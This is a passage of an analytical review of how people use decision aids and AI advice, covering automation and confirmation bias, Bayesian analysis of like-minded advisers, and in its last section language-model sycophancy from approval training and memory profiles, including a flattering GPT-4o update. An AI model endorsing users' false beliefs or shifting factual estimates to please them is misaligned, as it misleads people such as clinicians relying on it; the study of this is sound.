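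The second experiment also varied the low-scoring teacher's surname, which was either typically Dutch or El Amrani, a common name among Dutch people of Moroccan descent. Among the 792 participants of Dutch descent, 8.6 per cent let her go when she had a Dutch name and 12.3 per cent when she had a Moroccan one. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence, meaning that people follow advice mainly when it fits their prior beliefs or stereotypes. The result only just reached statistical significance, on a one-sided test. It also looks different once the source of the score is taken into account:

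| Source of the low score | Let go, Dutch surname | Let go, Moroccan surname |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 10.6% | 11.6% |
| Consultants | 6.2% | 12.9% |

Nearly all of the gap came from participants who thought that consultants produced the score. The difference between the two rows was not statistically significant, so the experiment does not show that an algorithm reduces stereotyping. It is also weak evidence that people follow algorithms selectively. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc cite better evidence from Kentucky, where judges were required to consider risk scores. After the requirement took effect, judges were more likely to accept a low score for a white defendant and to override a similar score for a black one.

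The third experiment used a survey of 1,345 Dutch civil servants, sent out in February 2021, the month after the Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal. The tax authorities had used a learning algorithm, with nationality among its inputs, to pick out benefit claims for scrutiny. Officials then checked those claims by hand and wrongly accused many families of fraud, disproportionately families of foreign descent.

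The civil servants showed no selective adherence. They were less likely to let the low-scoring teacher go if she had a Moroccan name, and the odds that they followed a score were about half as high when it came from an algorithm as when it came from consultants. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc attribute this to the scandal. Their explanation is supported by the 498 participants who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, who followed the two sources about equally (6.9 per cent for the algorithm and 8.8 for the consultants). It is plausible, but these participants were also civil servants rather than members of the public, and the two groups may differ in other ways. If the scandal did make officials more careful, a survey a few weeks later cannot show how long the effect lasted.

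### What caseworkers said about the scores

Surveys leave out how people talk themselves into or out of following advice. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams of caseworkers decided whether to investigate 207 reports of child abuse or neglect. Some teams, chosen at random, could see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the authorities would remove the child from home within two years. A score of 20 meant a 35 per cent chance of removal, and a score below 9 meant less than 5 per cent. These teams were told to discuss the report and reach an assessment before looking at the score.

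When the score matched their decision, the caseworkers acknowledged it and went on to the next report. One explained, "If your decision is supported, and it's not the opposite [...] you're good." Eiermann and colleagues found no case of anyone questioning a score that matched the team's decision.

Caseworkers paid much more attention to scores that contradicted their own judgment, and most of their comments were critical. One caseworker, surprised by a score, said, "For the most part it doesn't change what I think." A team that closed a case despite a score of 19 argued that the authorities had already investigated the family's earlier problems. Others objected that the tool put too much weight on old records or on a parent's drinking, or that it missed the details of the case. High scores changed only two decisions, both towards more scrutiny of the family. Across the reports, the scores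 were not significantly associated with the decisions.

Many of the objections were sound. The caseworkers' training had warned them that the score left out the current report, so a child with a fresh injury and no earlier contact with the authorities could score very low. But caseworkers had just as much reason to ask what a low score had missed when it agreed with their wish to close a case, and none of them did.

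The teams also ignored the probabilities on the screen and found mid-range scores useless. Nobody discussed what chance of removal would justify an investigation. Without such a threshold, a team can't tell which decision a score of 12 favors and can easily read it as support for either.

In *Better Together?*, a 2025 field experiment involving 4,681 families, caseworkers chose to consult a risk score in at least 73 per cent of decisions. Scores can also change what officials do. In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) evaluated 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors received a score alongside the usual case records. Access to the score led to more foster placements and services for the children at highest risk, little change for the others, and fewer later reports of maltreatment. The supervisors may have been more open to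 the score because it arrived with the case records, whereas the Douglas County teams had already made up their minds. This is only a guess, because the two counties also used their scores for different decisions.

### Wanting a particular answer

The team that closed a case despite a score of 19 may have shown confirmation bias by sticking to its first assessment. If its members also wanted to be rid of the case, their argument was motivated reasoning. The psychologist Ziva Kunda gave an influential account of motivated reasoning in 1990. As Selten and colleagues summarize it, people tend to stick with a conclusion they prefer, which leads them to select and process information in a biased way.

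Most people who want to set aside a risk score need a reason they can give to colleagues. They can easily find a true objection, because every model leaves something out. They show bias if they look for objections only when the score contradicts their own judgment.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc cite a series of experiments, including work by Baekgaard and colleagues (2019), in which public decision-makers gave more weight to information that fitted their beliefs and contested information that did not. They did so even with unambiguous information such as performance indicators. A user who can adjust her decision aid can change a weight until the recommendation suits her, without contesting the figures.

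Researchers have less direct evidence of motivated reasoning about AI advice than the frequent use of the term suggests. Neither the police experiment nor the school board experiments varied what participants stood to gain from an answer. Both measured a preference for advice that fitted participants' existing views, which a person with nothing at stake could also show. A better experiment would give some participants a reason to want one answer, for instance by having them announce it to a patient's family first, and compare how they and the other participants treated the same advice.

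### Clinicians who give way

Other experiments find the opposite problem. Sánchez describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent.

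Physicians defer to language models too, even when they don't have to consult one. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that use of the model was voluntary in the Lahore trial, where planted errors lowered physicians' diagnostic scores. Wrong advice can also be worse than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which incorrect recommendations made participants significantly less accurate than they were without help.

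All of these studies used a high rate of planted errors, and a trial of a working system had very different results. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with an AI's help, and that the AI was wrong in only 120 of them. Compared with their unaided diagnoses of the same cases, the pathologists went from wrong to right in 477 and became less accurate in 32. Only 12 of those 32 met the strict definition of adopting the AI's error.

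The same counts suggest that the pathologists ignored good advice more often than they adopted bad advice. They were right both with and without the AI in 4,327 cases, which leaves 428 in which they were presumably wrong both times. Since the AI was wrong in at most 120 cases, it must have given the right answer in at least 308 of those 428. If so, the pathologists corrected only about half of their mistakes, and they ignored right advice at least 25 times as often as they adopted wrong advice. They had far more chances to ignore a right answer than to adopt a wrong one, but that will be true with any good aid, so a hospital that worries only about automation bias may overlook the more common error.

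### What tips the balance

Experience makes people defer less. The very experienced radiologists lost less accuracy than the beginners. At a child abuse hotline, *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that newer workers' decisions tracked the risk score more closely than those of senior staff who had made such decisions before the tool arrived. But the confidence that stops a senior doctor from adopting a wrong answer can also stop her from accepting a right one. Experienced people can still defer too much. Saadeh and colleagues cite a 2023 trial in which clinicians at every level of expertise were vulnerable to automation bias. Being misled by the AI contributed to nearly half of the errors they made with its help, yet in interviews they denied that it had misled them.

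How people respond to advice also depends on whether they already have a view and how firmly they hold it. The Douglas County teams had just discussed each report and agreed on an answer, and they hardly ever changed it. In *What's the Difference?*, 81 members of the public read a list of symptoms and chose one of three diagnoses before hearing a recorded AI recommendation. They changed their diagnosis 45.7 per cent of the time when the recommendation contradicted it and 1.2 per cent of the time when it agreed. Choosing an answer first evidently does little to stop advice from swaying people who have few grounds for their choice.

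Those participants seemed to show both biases. They deferred to the AI nearly half the time, which looks like automation bias. Their confidence also rose by 0.96 points on a seven-point scale when the AI agreed with them and fell by only 0.09 when it disagreed, which *What's the Difference?* interprets as confirmation bias. But an unbiased person could show the same asymmetry. Suppose she gives her own diagnosis a 60 per cent chance and each of two alternatives 20 per cent, and the AI is right 70 per cent of the time, with its errors split evenly. If the AI agrees with her, her diagnosis rises to 88 per cent. If it recommends an alternative, her diagnosis falls to 35 per cent and the AI's rises to 54 per cent. She then switches to the AI's diagnosis and is almost as confident in it as she was in her own.

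Among participants who kept their diagnosis after the AI contradicted it, confidence fell by only 0.36 points. But this group probably included the people who trusted the AI least, and they had good reason not to be swayed by it.

People defer more to advice when their workload is heavy. The pathologists' average reliance on the AI rose from 0.49 to 0.55 when the ten-second timer was running. Rosbach and colleagues had expected the timer to strengthen confirmation bias, but the link between how close the AI's advice was to the experts' own judgement and how much they agreed with it became slightly weaker. They suggest that people in a hurry accept advice whether or not it fits what they think. *Stuck on Suggestions* analyses 560 assessments of the same kind and found that experts crossed a clinically important threshold to side with the AI 67 times. They abandoned a correct judgement in 38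 of those cases and corrected a wrong one in 29. The timer did not make the harmful switches more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

Effort has a similar effect outside medicine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with 2,784 people in which participants were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion if doing so took extra work or if they had a favourable attitude to AI.

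Finally, people defer more to an aid that they have seen succeed. The radiologists in Dratsch's study had watched the supposed product get ten mammograms right in a row. Selten and colleagues note that automation bias occurs mainly in fields with a long history of highly reliable systems, whereas AI is fairly new to police work. Telling people that an aid is accurate does not seem to have the same effect. The school board participants read that the score was 95 per cent accurate, but only about one in nine followed it. The tasks differed in too many ways to be sure of this.

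### The human check on a matched aid

Hospitals and public bodies often rely on the person who makes the final decision to catch the software's mistakes. In these studies, people looked hardest for a mistake when the advice contradicted them. Participants in *What's the Difference?* took an average of 6.0 seconds to make a final choice when the advice contradicted them and 2.7 seconds when it agreed, and the caseworkers criticised only the scores they disagreed with. This human check works when the person and the software make different mistakes.

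The Dutch benefits scandal shows what can happen when an algorithm and the officials who review its selections make the same mistake. Officials reviewed the selections by hand, but the national data protection authority ruled that both the automated selection and the officials' own investigations were discriminatory. That algorithm was not tailored to the officials, but an aid that learns from its user's decisions can reproduce the problem for each user individually.

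Dr Rao's aid, for example, learned her mistake about office workers from her records, so it recommends waiting in the same cases where she would wrongly wait. With an ordinary aid, the outcome would depend on how experienced and busy she was and how far she trusted the software. With this one, she waits whether she is confident and follows her own judgement or is tired and follows the aid, so confirmation bias and automation bias lead to the same decision.

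Frequent agreement may also have a slower effect. Dr Rao seldom learns whether an untreated patient had the disease, so she may judge her aid by how often she agrees with it, and she will agree with a matched aid very often. Like the radiologists after ten good suggestions, she may come to trust it more than its accuracy justifies. If it then misreads an X-ray and contradicts her correct diagnosis, she could defer to it. The same trust could also help her accept the aid's advice when it correctly contradicts her. None of these experiments followed users of a matched aid for long enough to show which happens more often.

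How well a user can check an aid depends on what the aid has copied from them. Dr Sen's aid has copied only her ratio, so she and the aid can still correct each other's factual errors, but neither can check the ratio they share.

Someone else could check the decision, but an aid matched to the user's values makes that harder too. In Douglas County, one team decided to close a case but worried that a supervisor would overturn the decision because the score was high. The gap between the score and the decision was a sign that the case needed another look. A supervisor who opened Dr Rao's file would see no such gap, because the doctor and the aid agreed.

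## How much a like-minded adviser's agreement is worth

An aid's agreement should raise a doctor's confidence less if the aid was likely to agree with her even if she were wrong. Bayes' rule gives the size of the increase.

### An independent opinion and an echo

Suppose Dr Anwar has to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient has tuberculosis, and she is right 70 per cent of the time. Her aid is right 80 per cent of the time, and its mistakes are independent of hers, so it is as accurate on the cases she gets wrong as on the ones she gets right. In 100 cases, both are right in 56 (0.7 × 0.8) and both are wrong in 6 (0.3 × 0.2). They therefore agree in 62 cases, and she is right in 56 of those, or 90 per cent. They disagree in the other 38, and she is right in 14 of those, or 37 per cent.

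Now suppose that in a share c of cases, chosen at random, the aid repeats her answer. It might do this because it predicts her choices from her past decisions. In the other cases it works as before. The chance that she is right, given that the aid agrees, becomes

[0.7 × c + 0.56 × (1 − c)] / [c + 0.62 × (1 − c)]

| Share of echoes (c) | They agree | She is right when they agree | They disagree | She is right when they disagree | Aid's own accuracy |
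|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | 90% | 38% | 37% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 81% | 78% | 19% | 37% | 75% |
| 0.9 | 96% | 71% | 4% | 37% | 71% |
| 1 | 100% | 70% | 0% | – | 70% |

As the aid echoes Dr Anwar more often, its agreement soon becomes worth very little, but its disagreement remains just as informative. An aid that contradicts her cannot be repeating her answer. If c is the share of cases in which it echoes her, the chance that she is right when it disagrees is 0.14 × (1 − c) divided by 0.38 × (1 − c), which is about 0.37 for any c below 1. However, she gets fewer warnings as c rises. Of the 30 cases in 100 that she gets wrong, an independent aid contradicts her in 24, an aid that echoes her half the time in 12, and one that echoes her nine times in ten in two or three.

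A hospital that tested only the aid's accuracy could easily miss this. At c = 0.5, the aid's agreement should raise Dr Anwar's confidence by 8 percentage points instead of 20, but accuracy falls only from 80 to 75 per cent, which may seem acceptable in an aid that doctors are willing to use. A better check would be to run the aid on the same cases with and without the doctor's records, and count how often the records change its answer to match hers.

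An average value of c can also mislead, because a real aid echoes its user more in some cases than in others. Dr Rao's aid copied her mistake about office workers but may be independent of her on everyone else. Its agreement could then be worth nothing for an office worker and the full 20 points for a farmer.

### Counting the same evidence twice

An aid that mostly echoes a doctor does harm when she treats its agreement as an independent second opinion. If she knows that it mostly echoes her, she can safely ignore its agreement. Suppose Dr Anwar orders a conclusive further test whenever she is less than 85 per cent sure. Without an aid, she tests all 100 patients and corrects all 30 of her mistakes. With an independent aid, she skips the test in the 62 cases where they agree, and misses 6 mistakes. If the aid echoes her half the time and she doesn't know it, she skips the test in 81 cases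 and misses 18 mistakes. If it echoes her 90 per cent of the time (c = 0.9), she misses about 28.

Asking the adviser again makes the user more overconfident. If she treats each agreement as a fresh opinion from an adviser who is right 80 per cent of the time, each one multiplies her estimated odds of being right by four. Three agreements raise her confidence from 70 per cent to 99, but if the adviser is only repeating her view, she is still right 70 per cent of the time. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes a similar process in which a chatbot picks examples that fit the user's hypothesis. A user who assumes that the examples are representative grows steadily surer without getting any closer to the truth, even if she has no confirmation bias of her own.

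An aid can also duplicate a doctor's evidence without copying her conclusion. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, give the example of a physician who does not realise that a recommendation already takes account of key test results, and adds them in again. They define the value of an aid to a particular person as

v(A | H) = v(A, H) − v(H)

where v(H) is how much the person's own information can reduce her expected loss, and v(A, H) is how much her information and the aid's can reduce it together. This can be much larger or much smaller than the value of the aid on its own. Suppose 2 per cent of patients have a rare disease, and Dr Sen treats above 25 per cent. Her examination of one patient multiplies the odds by five, which brings the probability to 9 per cent. If the aid independently finds something else that multiplies the odds by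 five, the probability rises to 34 per cent and she should treat, though neither finding would have been enough alone. But if both findings come from the same shadow on the same X-ray, the probability is still 9 per cent, and a doctor who counts the shadow twice will treat a patient she should not.

Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, work out when this mistake makes assistance worse than none. In their model, λ is the share of the aid's evidence that the user already has. If she ignores the overlap and gives the aid full weight, she does worse than she would alone whenever λ is above one half and the aid has less than (2λ − 1) times as much evidence as she has. At λ = 0.9, the aid makes her worse off if it has less than 80 per cent as much evidence as she has. Below that threshold, a more capable aid can do more damage than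 a weaker one, because it gives her more evidence to count twice.

Her yes-or-no answers become only slightly less accurate, however. By the model's formula, someone who is right 70 per cent of the time alone is still right about 69 per cent of the time in the worst case. Counting shared evidence twice mostly pushes her further toward the answer she already favoured, so it seldom changes her answer, but it can greatly inflate her confidence. This is most dangerous when the next step depends on how sure she is, as with Dr Anwar's extra test.

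Kong and colleagues also analysed data from online workers who answered multiple-choice questions before and after seeing an AI's answer. Accuracy rose from 61 to 82 per cent, yet the workers gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the weight they should have. A model in which they completely ignored the overlap between the AI's evidence and their own fitted the data very badly. Double-counting posed little danger to these workers, because at the weight they gave the AI, the model predicts harm only if more than about 86 per cent of the AI's evidence is shared with the user. The estimated overlap was 7 per cent for GPT-4o and 13 per cent for a smaller model. However, neither AI had been fitted to the people who used it, so the data do not show how people cope when the overlap is large.

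### Why a rational person may still choose a biased adviser

People may have reasons other than comfort for consulting an adviser who shares their leaning. The political scientist Randall Calvert showed in 1985 that a rational decision-maker should sometimes practise selective exposure, choosing sources that share their bias, even when biased advice is no easier to get than any other. Myers (1998) applies the idea to foreign policy in *When biased advice is a good thing*. If an adviser who usually favours a policy comes out against it, the leader gets a clearer warning that something is badly wrong with it than a neutral adviser could give.

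A small example shows how this works. Two advisers look at the same scan, which can be bad, doubtful or clear:

| Scan | Among patients with the disease | Among patients without it |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 60% | 10% |
| Doubtful | 30% | 30% |
| Clear | 10% | 60% |

Each adviser answers only "treat" or "wait". The cautious adviser recommends treatment only if the scan is bad, while the eager adviser also recommends it if the scan is doubtful. Dr Anwar gives the patient a 20 per cent chance of having the disease, and her treatment threshold is 50 per cent. A recommendation to treat can change her mind only if

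[p / (1 − p)] × [P(recommendation | disease) / P(recommendation | no disease)] > H / B

This is the threshold rule with the evidence from the recommendation multiplied in. Dr Anwar's H/B is 1. A "treat" recommendation from the eager adviser multiplies her odds by 0.9/0.4, or 2.25. That raises her probability to 36 per cent, so she would wait whatever the eager adviser recommended. A "treat" recommendation from the cautious adviser multiplies her odds by 0.6/0.1, or 6, and raises her probability to 60 per cent. Only the adviser who shares her inclination to wait can persuade her to treat. When the cautious adviser recommends waiting, as she would expect, her odds fall by a factor of only 2.25.

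Suen (2004) argues in *The Self-Perpetuation of Biased Beliefs* that a person predisposed to one action has little use for an adviser who recommends the alternative too readily. She therefore picks a like-minded one, whose advice tends to reinforce what she already believed. Suppose Dr Malik has the same threshold as Dr Anwar but gives the same patient an 80 per cent chance of having the disease. By the same reasoning, only the eager adviser is useful to him. The scan comes back doubtful. Dr Anwar's adviser recommends waiting, and her probability falls to 10 per cent. Dr Malik's recommends treating, and his rises to 90 per cent. Both doctors chose their advisers sensibly and updated correctly on the recommendation, which was all they heard. But a doubtful scan is equally common in patients with and without the disease, so it should not have changed either doctor's estimate.

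Dr Anwar's estimate may now stop changing. If a second cautious adviser looked at a new scan and recommended treatment, her estimate would rise only to 40 per cent and she would still wait. No single further opinion of this kind can change her decision, so if asking takes time or money, she has a reason to stop asking. Suen finds that a biased belief can become permanent in this way when getting information takes time or money.

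The result depends on coarse advice, which leaves out most of what the adviser saw. If either adviser had reported that the scan was doubtful, both doctors would have kept their original probabilities. This is another reason for an aid to show a probability and the findings behind it as well as a recommendation. Calvert's argument also requires an adviser whose recommendation can change with the evidence. The cautious adviser leans towards waiting but still looks at the scan, whereas an aid that only predicts its user's choice has no reason to recommend anything else.

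### Shared aims make advice more useful

Letterie and Swank (1997), in *Learning and signalling by advisor selection*, put Calvert's question into a formal model. A policy maker can keep things as they are, which is worth 0 to her, or adopt a project worth p + ε. Here p is her own leaning towards the project and ε is an unknown that could lie anywhere between −t and t with equal probability. An adviser knows ε, would get a + ε from the project, and answers only yes or no. He answers yes when a + ε is at least 0. If she follows his advice, her expected gain is

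(1 / 2t) × [p × (t + a) + ½ × (t² − a²)]

Advice helps her most when the adviser's leaning, a, equals her own, p. Suppose t = 10 and p = 4. Without advice she adopts the project and gains 4 on average. An adviser with no leaning raises this to 4.5, and one with her own leaning raises it to 4.9. An adviser whose leaning is below −2 is no help, because she would adopt the project even if he advised against it.

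If she also has to convince somebody else, the like-minded adviser's yes is less persuasive than the neutral adviser's. It implies that ε is 3 on average, while the neutral adviser's yes implies 5. A member of parliament with a leaning of −4 would therefore vote for the project on the neutral adviser's word but not on the like-minded one's. Similarly, a supervisor who weighs the two mistakes differently from a doctor should be less impressed when the doctor's matched aid supports the doctor's judgment.

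*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gives the classic explanation of why shared aims make a report credible. A well-informed sender reports to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. If their preferences differ, the sender cannot credibly pass on everything he knows, and in effect reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in. Suppose the right dose of a drug lies anywhere from 0 to 1 with equal probability, and an adviser always wants the doctor to give 0.1 more than she thinks right. She can't take his exact figures literally, because he would inflate them if she did. The most he can credibly tell her is whether the right dose is above or below 0.3. If it is exactly 0.3, he wants her to give 0.4, which is midway between the 0.15 she would give after hearing "below" and the 0.65 she would give after hearing "above", so he has no reason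 to misreport on either side. If he wanted her to give 0.25 more, he could credibly tell her nothing useful. Crawford and Sobel show that, under further assumptions, the receiver does better as their preferences become more similar.

An adviser in this model chooses his words for their effect, but a program that calculates a dose from laboratory results does not, so information would not be withheld just because the program's settings differed from the doctor's values. The company that built the program may have its own interests, however, and if it profits from higher doses, it could tune the program to recommend them. The doctor then has reason to discount the recommendations, and matching the program's settings to her values will not help unless she can also check the figures.

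### Different opinions as a reason to look harder

Crawford and Sobel assume that the sender already has his information, whereas Che and Kartik (2009), in *Opinions as Incentives*, study an adviser who must first look for it. The adviser and the decision-maker both want an action as close as possible to the truth, but they disagree about where the truth probably lies. The decision-maker's best guess is 0 and the adviser's is μ. The adviser chooses how hard to search, and if he finds evidence, he can show it or withhold it but can't falsify it.

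If he finds evidence, they both give it a weight ρ between 0 and 1, and their disagreement shrinks from μ to (1 − ρ) × μ. When the result of the search is public, he therefore gains

(reduction in uncertainty) + μ² − [(1 − ρ) × μ]²

The two terms in μ are what Che and Kartik call the persuasion motive. If μ is 2 and ρ is one half, they add 4 − 1 = 3 to the adviser's reward for finding evidence. A like-minded adviser has a μ of 0, so the terms add nothing. An adviser who disagrees with the decision maker expects the evidence to move her toward his view, so he works harder to find it. If the search is private, he has another motive, because she will suspect an adviser who reports no evidence of hiding it.

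Her suspicion is justified, since he does withhold some of the evidence that would push her away from his view. Che and Kartik prove that when the difference of opinion is small, the gain from his extra effort still outweighs the loss from withheld evidence, so a perfectly like-minded adviser is never the best choice. A small difference in aims does not bring the same net gain, because an adviser who simply wants a higher number than she does has no reason to expect the evidence to persuade her. In their numerical example, she does worse as his aims begin to differ from hers, and does better than with a like-minded adviser only if the difference is large.

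They also consider a decision-maker with confirmation bias who tends to ignore evidence far from her own view. An adviser with extreme opinions expects her to ignore him and has less reason to search, so moderate disagreement works better. They offer little evidence from outside the model. In a simple regression, majority opinions of the US Supreme Court were longer when more judges dissented, which may reflect more effort but could also mean that hard cases need longer opinions.

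*When Is a Contrarian Adviser Optimal?* (Evans and Reiche, 2023) compares a conformist adviser, who is biased towards the action the decision-maker would take without advice, with a contrarian, who is biased against it. If only coarse information is available, the contrarian acquires more of it on average and is the better choice. If detailed information is easy to acquire, the conformist is better when most possible cases cluster around the middle, and the contrarian is better when they fall into two separate groups.

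These results apply only partly to software. Che and Kartik also prove that a like-minded adviser is best if the adviser's effort is fixed. An ordinary decision aid runs the same calculation whether or not its advice is likely to differ from the user's opinion, so disagreement would not make it search harder for persuasive evidence. A designer who wanted that extra search would have to build it in, for example by instructing the aid to look for evidence against the doctor's first diagnosis.

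### Trading shared values against accuracy

Someone who has to choose between aids will often find that the one closest to her values is not the most accurate. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* treats this as a problem of delegation, in which a person decides whether to let an agent choose for her. If the two share values, she should hand over every possible decision only if she totally trusts the agent's beliefs. In symbols,

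E[X | agent's expectation of X ≥ t] ≥ t

for every quantity X and every number t. Whenever she learns that the agent expects a quantity to be at least t, she must come to expect at least t herself. If their values may differ, the condition is harsher still. Learning the agent's beliefs and values would have to bring her round to its preference between any two actions, which in practice requires nearly perfect alignment.

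For a limited range of decisions, Alice can accept an adviser who is much less aligned with her. In one of the article's examples, a box contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, and she can open it and take what is inside or leave it and get nothing. On her own, she always opens it and gets 2 on average. Bob knows one value that is not in the box, but half the time he values opening it 4 more than she does, and half the time 3 less. If he decides for her, she gets 1.92 on average, so she should decide for herself. With Bob's knowledge and her own tastes, she would get 2.33, so his knowledge adds 0.33 to her average and the difference in tastes takes away 0.42. (A scoring rule in the article leads to the same conclusion, but the published total omits two of Bob's correct decisions, which makes the gap look larger.) If Bob could see into the box, she would get more than 3 on average and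 should delegate despite the same difference in tastes.

Dr Rao's case has the same structure. An accurate aid with a fixed ratio of 1:5 would not have matched her 1:9, but it would have recommended treatment for the office worker at 18 per cent, which the aid that learned from her records did not. The most aligned human adviser is not always worth keeping either. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) models a leader who can consult an aligned but less informed adviser, a better-informed but more biased one, or both. As the informed adviser's bias grows, the leader may first drop the aligned adviser, because that keeps the informed one truthful. The leader replaces the informed adviser only when the bias grows further.

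### Matching the aims without matching the beliefs

Shared aims make a recommendation easier to interpret. An aid with Dr Anwar's own ratio recommends treatment only when it puts the probability of disease above 50 per cent, whereas one with Dr Sen's ratio does so at anything above 25 per cent. So when the recommendation from her own aid differs from her judgement, Dr Anwar knows that they disagree about the facts and can look for the reason. When the recommendation from Dr Sen's aid differs, she and the aid may agree entirely about the facts. Matching the values removes such disagreements, so any that remain are about the facts and could show that she is wrong.

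Shared beliefs and errors remove the useful disagreements. They raise c in the table and λ in Kong and colleagues' model, so agreement becomes more frequent but worth less. Fitting an aid to a user's past decisions, rather than to a ratio she has stated, carries this risk.

Some similarity in judgement may still help keep a user's trust. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) distinguishes an aligned model, which builds trust, from a complementary model, which corrects the user's errors. A system that switched between the two raised the combined accuracy of the person and the AI by up to 9 per cent over a standard model, although each of the two models alone was less accurate than the standard one. Such a system can work only if it contradicts the user when she is likely to be wrong. It could not identify those cases from her own records without something else to check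 them against.

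## When fitting a language model to a user changes its factual answers

Dr Anwar's aid stores her values as one number and calculates the patient's probability separately, so changing that number cannot affect the probability. A language model doesn't keep the two separate. If she writes in a chatbot's custom instructions that she dislikes needless treatment, that sentence becomes part of the text the model uses to generate its whole answer, including the estimate, the evidence, the recommendation and the tone. The model might then estimate the man's chance of tuberculosis at 22 per cent, when it would have given another doctor an estimate of 35 per cent.

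Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. Dr Anwar's dislike of needless treatment carries no information about the man's lungs, so it should not change the model's estimate. Her opinion that he has bronchitis is different, because she may have noticed something she didn't mention. The model may be right to lower its estimate slightly in response, but it is sycophantic if it lowers the estimate further than her opinion justifies.

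### Why training on approval rewards agreement

A base model learns to predict text. To turn it into a chatbot, developers often ask human raters which of two answers they prefer, train a second model (the reward model) to predict those preferences, and adjust the chatbot towards answers the reward model scores highly. If the raters prefer answers that agree with the user, the reward model learns to favour agreement.

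Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this makes a chatbot more sycophantic. In an idealised version of the training,

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

where β is how hard the training pushes towards high rewards. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the base model endorses it 20 per cent of the time. If endorsing it earns 1 more point of reward than correcting it, and β is 1, the odds of endorsement rise from 0.25 to 0.25 × 2.72 = 0.68, or 40 per cent. If correcting it earned more, the same training would make endorsement rarer.

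To see which is more common, Shapira and colleagues took questions that contained a user's mistake, generated 64 endorsing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them with public reward models. The endorsing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. Approval training therefore seems to encourage models to correct most mistakes but endorse a large minority. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward for answers that endorse a false belief. In the example, a penalty of 1 would cancel the effect. They did not train a model this way, and the penalty requires software that can reliably detect agreement.

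On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. It began withdrawing the update three days later because of this behavior. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the one that had kept sycophancy in check. Some expert testers felt before the release that something was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users who had tried the update and seemed to like it.

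Approval training is only part of the explanation. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models from five families at successive stages of training. When a claim about the answer came before the question, even the base models shifted towards it, and they shifted further when the claim was attributed to a professor than to an unreliable source. Base models largely did not drop an answer because the user objected, but every version with later training showed this behaviour. A stored profile resembles the first case because it also comes before the question. Better approval training might therefore stop a chatbot from backing down when its user objects, yet still leave it leaning towards whatever the user's profile contains.

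Yao and colleagues also distinguish a model's confidence in an answer from how much a claim changes that confidence. Suppose a model puts the odds of tuberculosis over bronchitis at 20 to 1, and a doctor's remark lowers them to 3 to 1. A count of changed answers would miss this effect, because the model's answer is still tuberculosis. But the probability of tuberculosis has fallen from 95 per cent to 75, which could matter a great deal to a doctor deciding whether to order another test.

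### What memory and profiles add

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected real conversations from 38 American college students, who each used a study chatbot for two weeks and sent it 90 queries on average. They then gave five models requests for personal advice, with and without a student's history, and measured how often the advice did not fault the user.

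A memory profile, a short summary of the user drawn from the conversations, increased this kind of agreement by 45 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 per cent for GPT 4.1 Mini. It made no significant difference for Llama 4 Scout or GPT 5.1. Llama 4 Scout also became 15 per cent more agreeable when the earlier conversation was synthetic and unrelated to the user, so some of the effect may come from having any long conversation in the context. In a separate task, models' explanations of politics moved closer to a student's views only when the models could infer those views accurately.

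*Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions that have an answer key, which personal advice lacks. In invented conversations, a user expressed a misconception about science or medicine, or a norm that would excuse an act most people think wrong. Commercial memory systems turned each conversation into short notes, and a model later answered a related question with the notes in its prompt. The study counted how often a model that had answered correctly without any history switched to the user's wrong answer. The results for GPT-5.2 were as follows.

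| What the model saw | Science and medicine | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| The full earlier conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

This is better news for a value-matched aid than it looks, because the factual answers hardly changed. Such an aid is supposed to follow its user's values, though not to the point of excusing things nearly everyone condemns. However, the factual questions were multiple-choice, and GPT-5.2 got 88 per cent of them right unaided. A user's views could more easily influence an estimate that could reasonably be 10 or 20 per cent.

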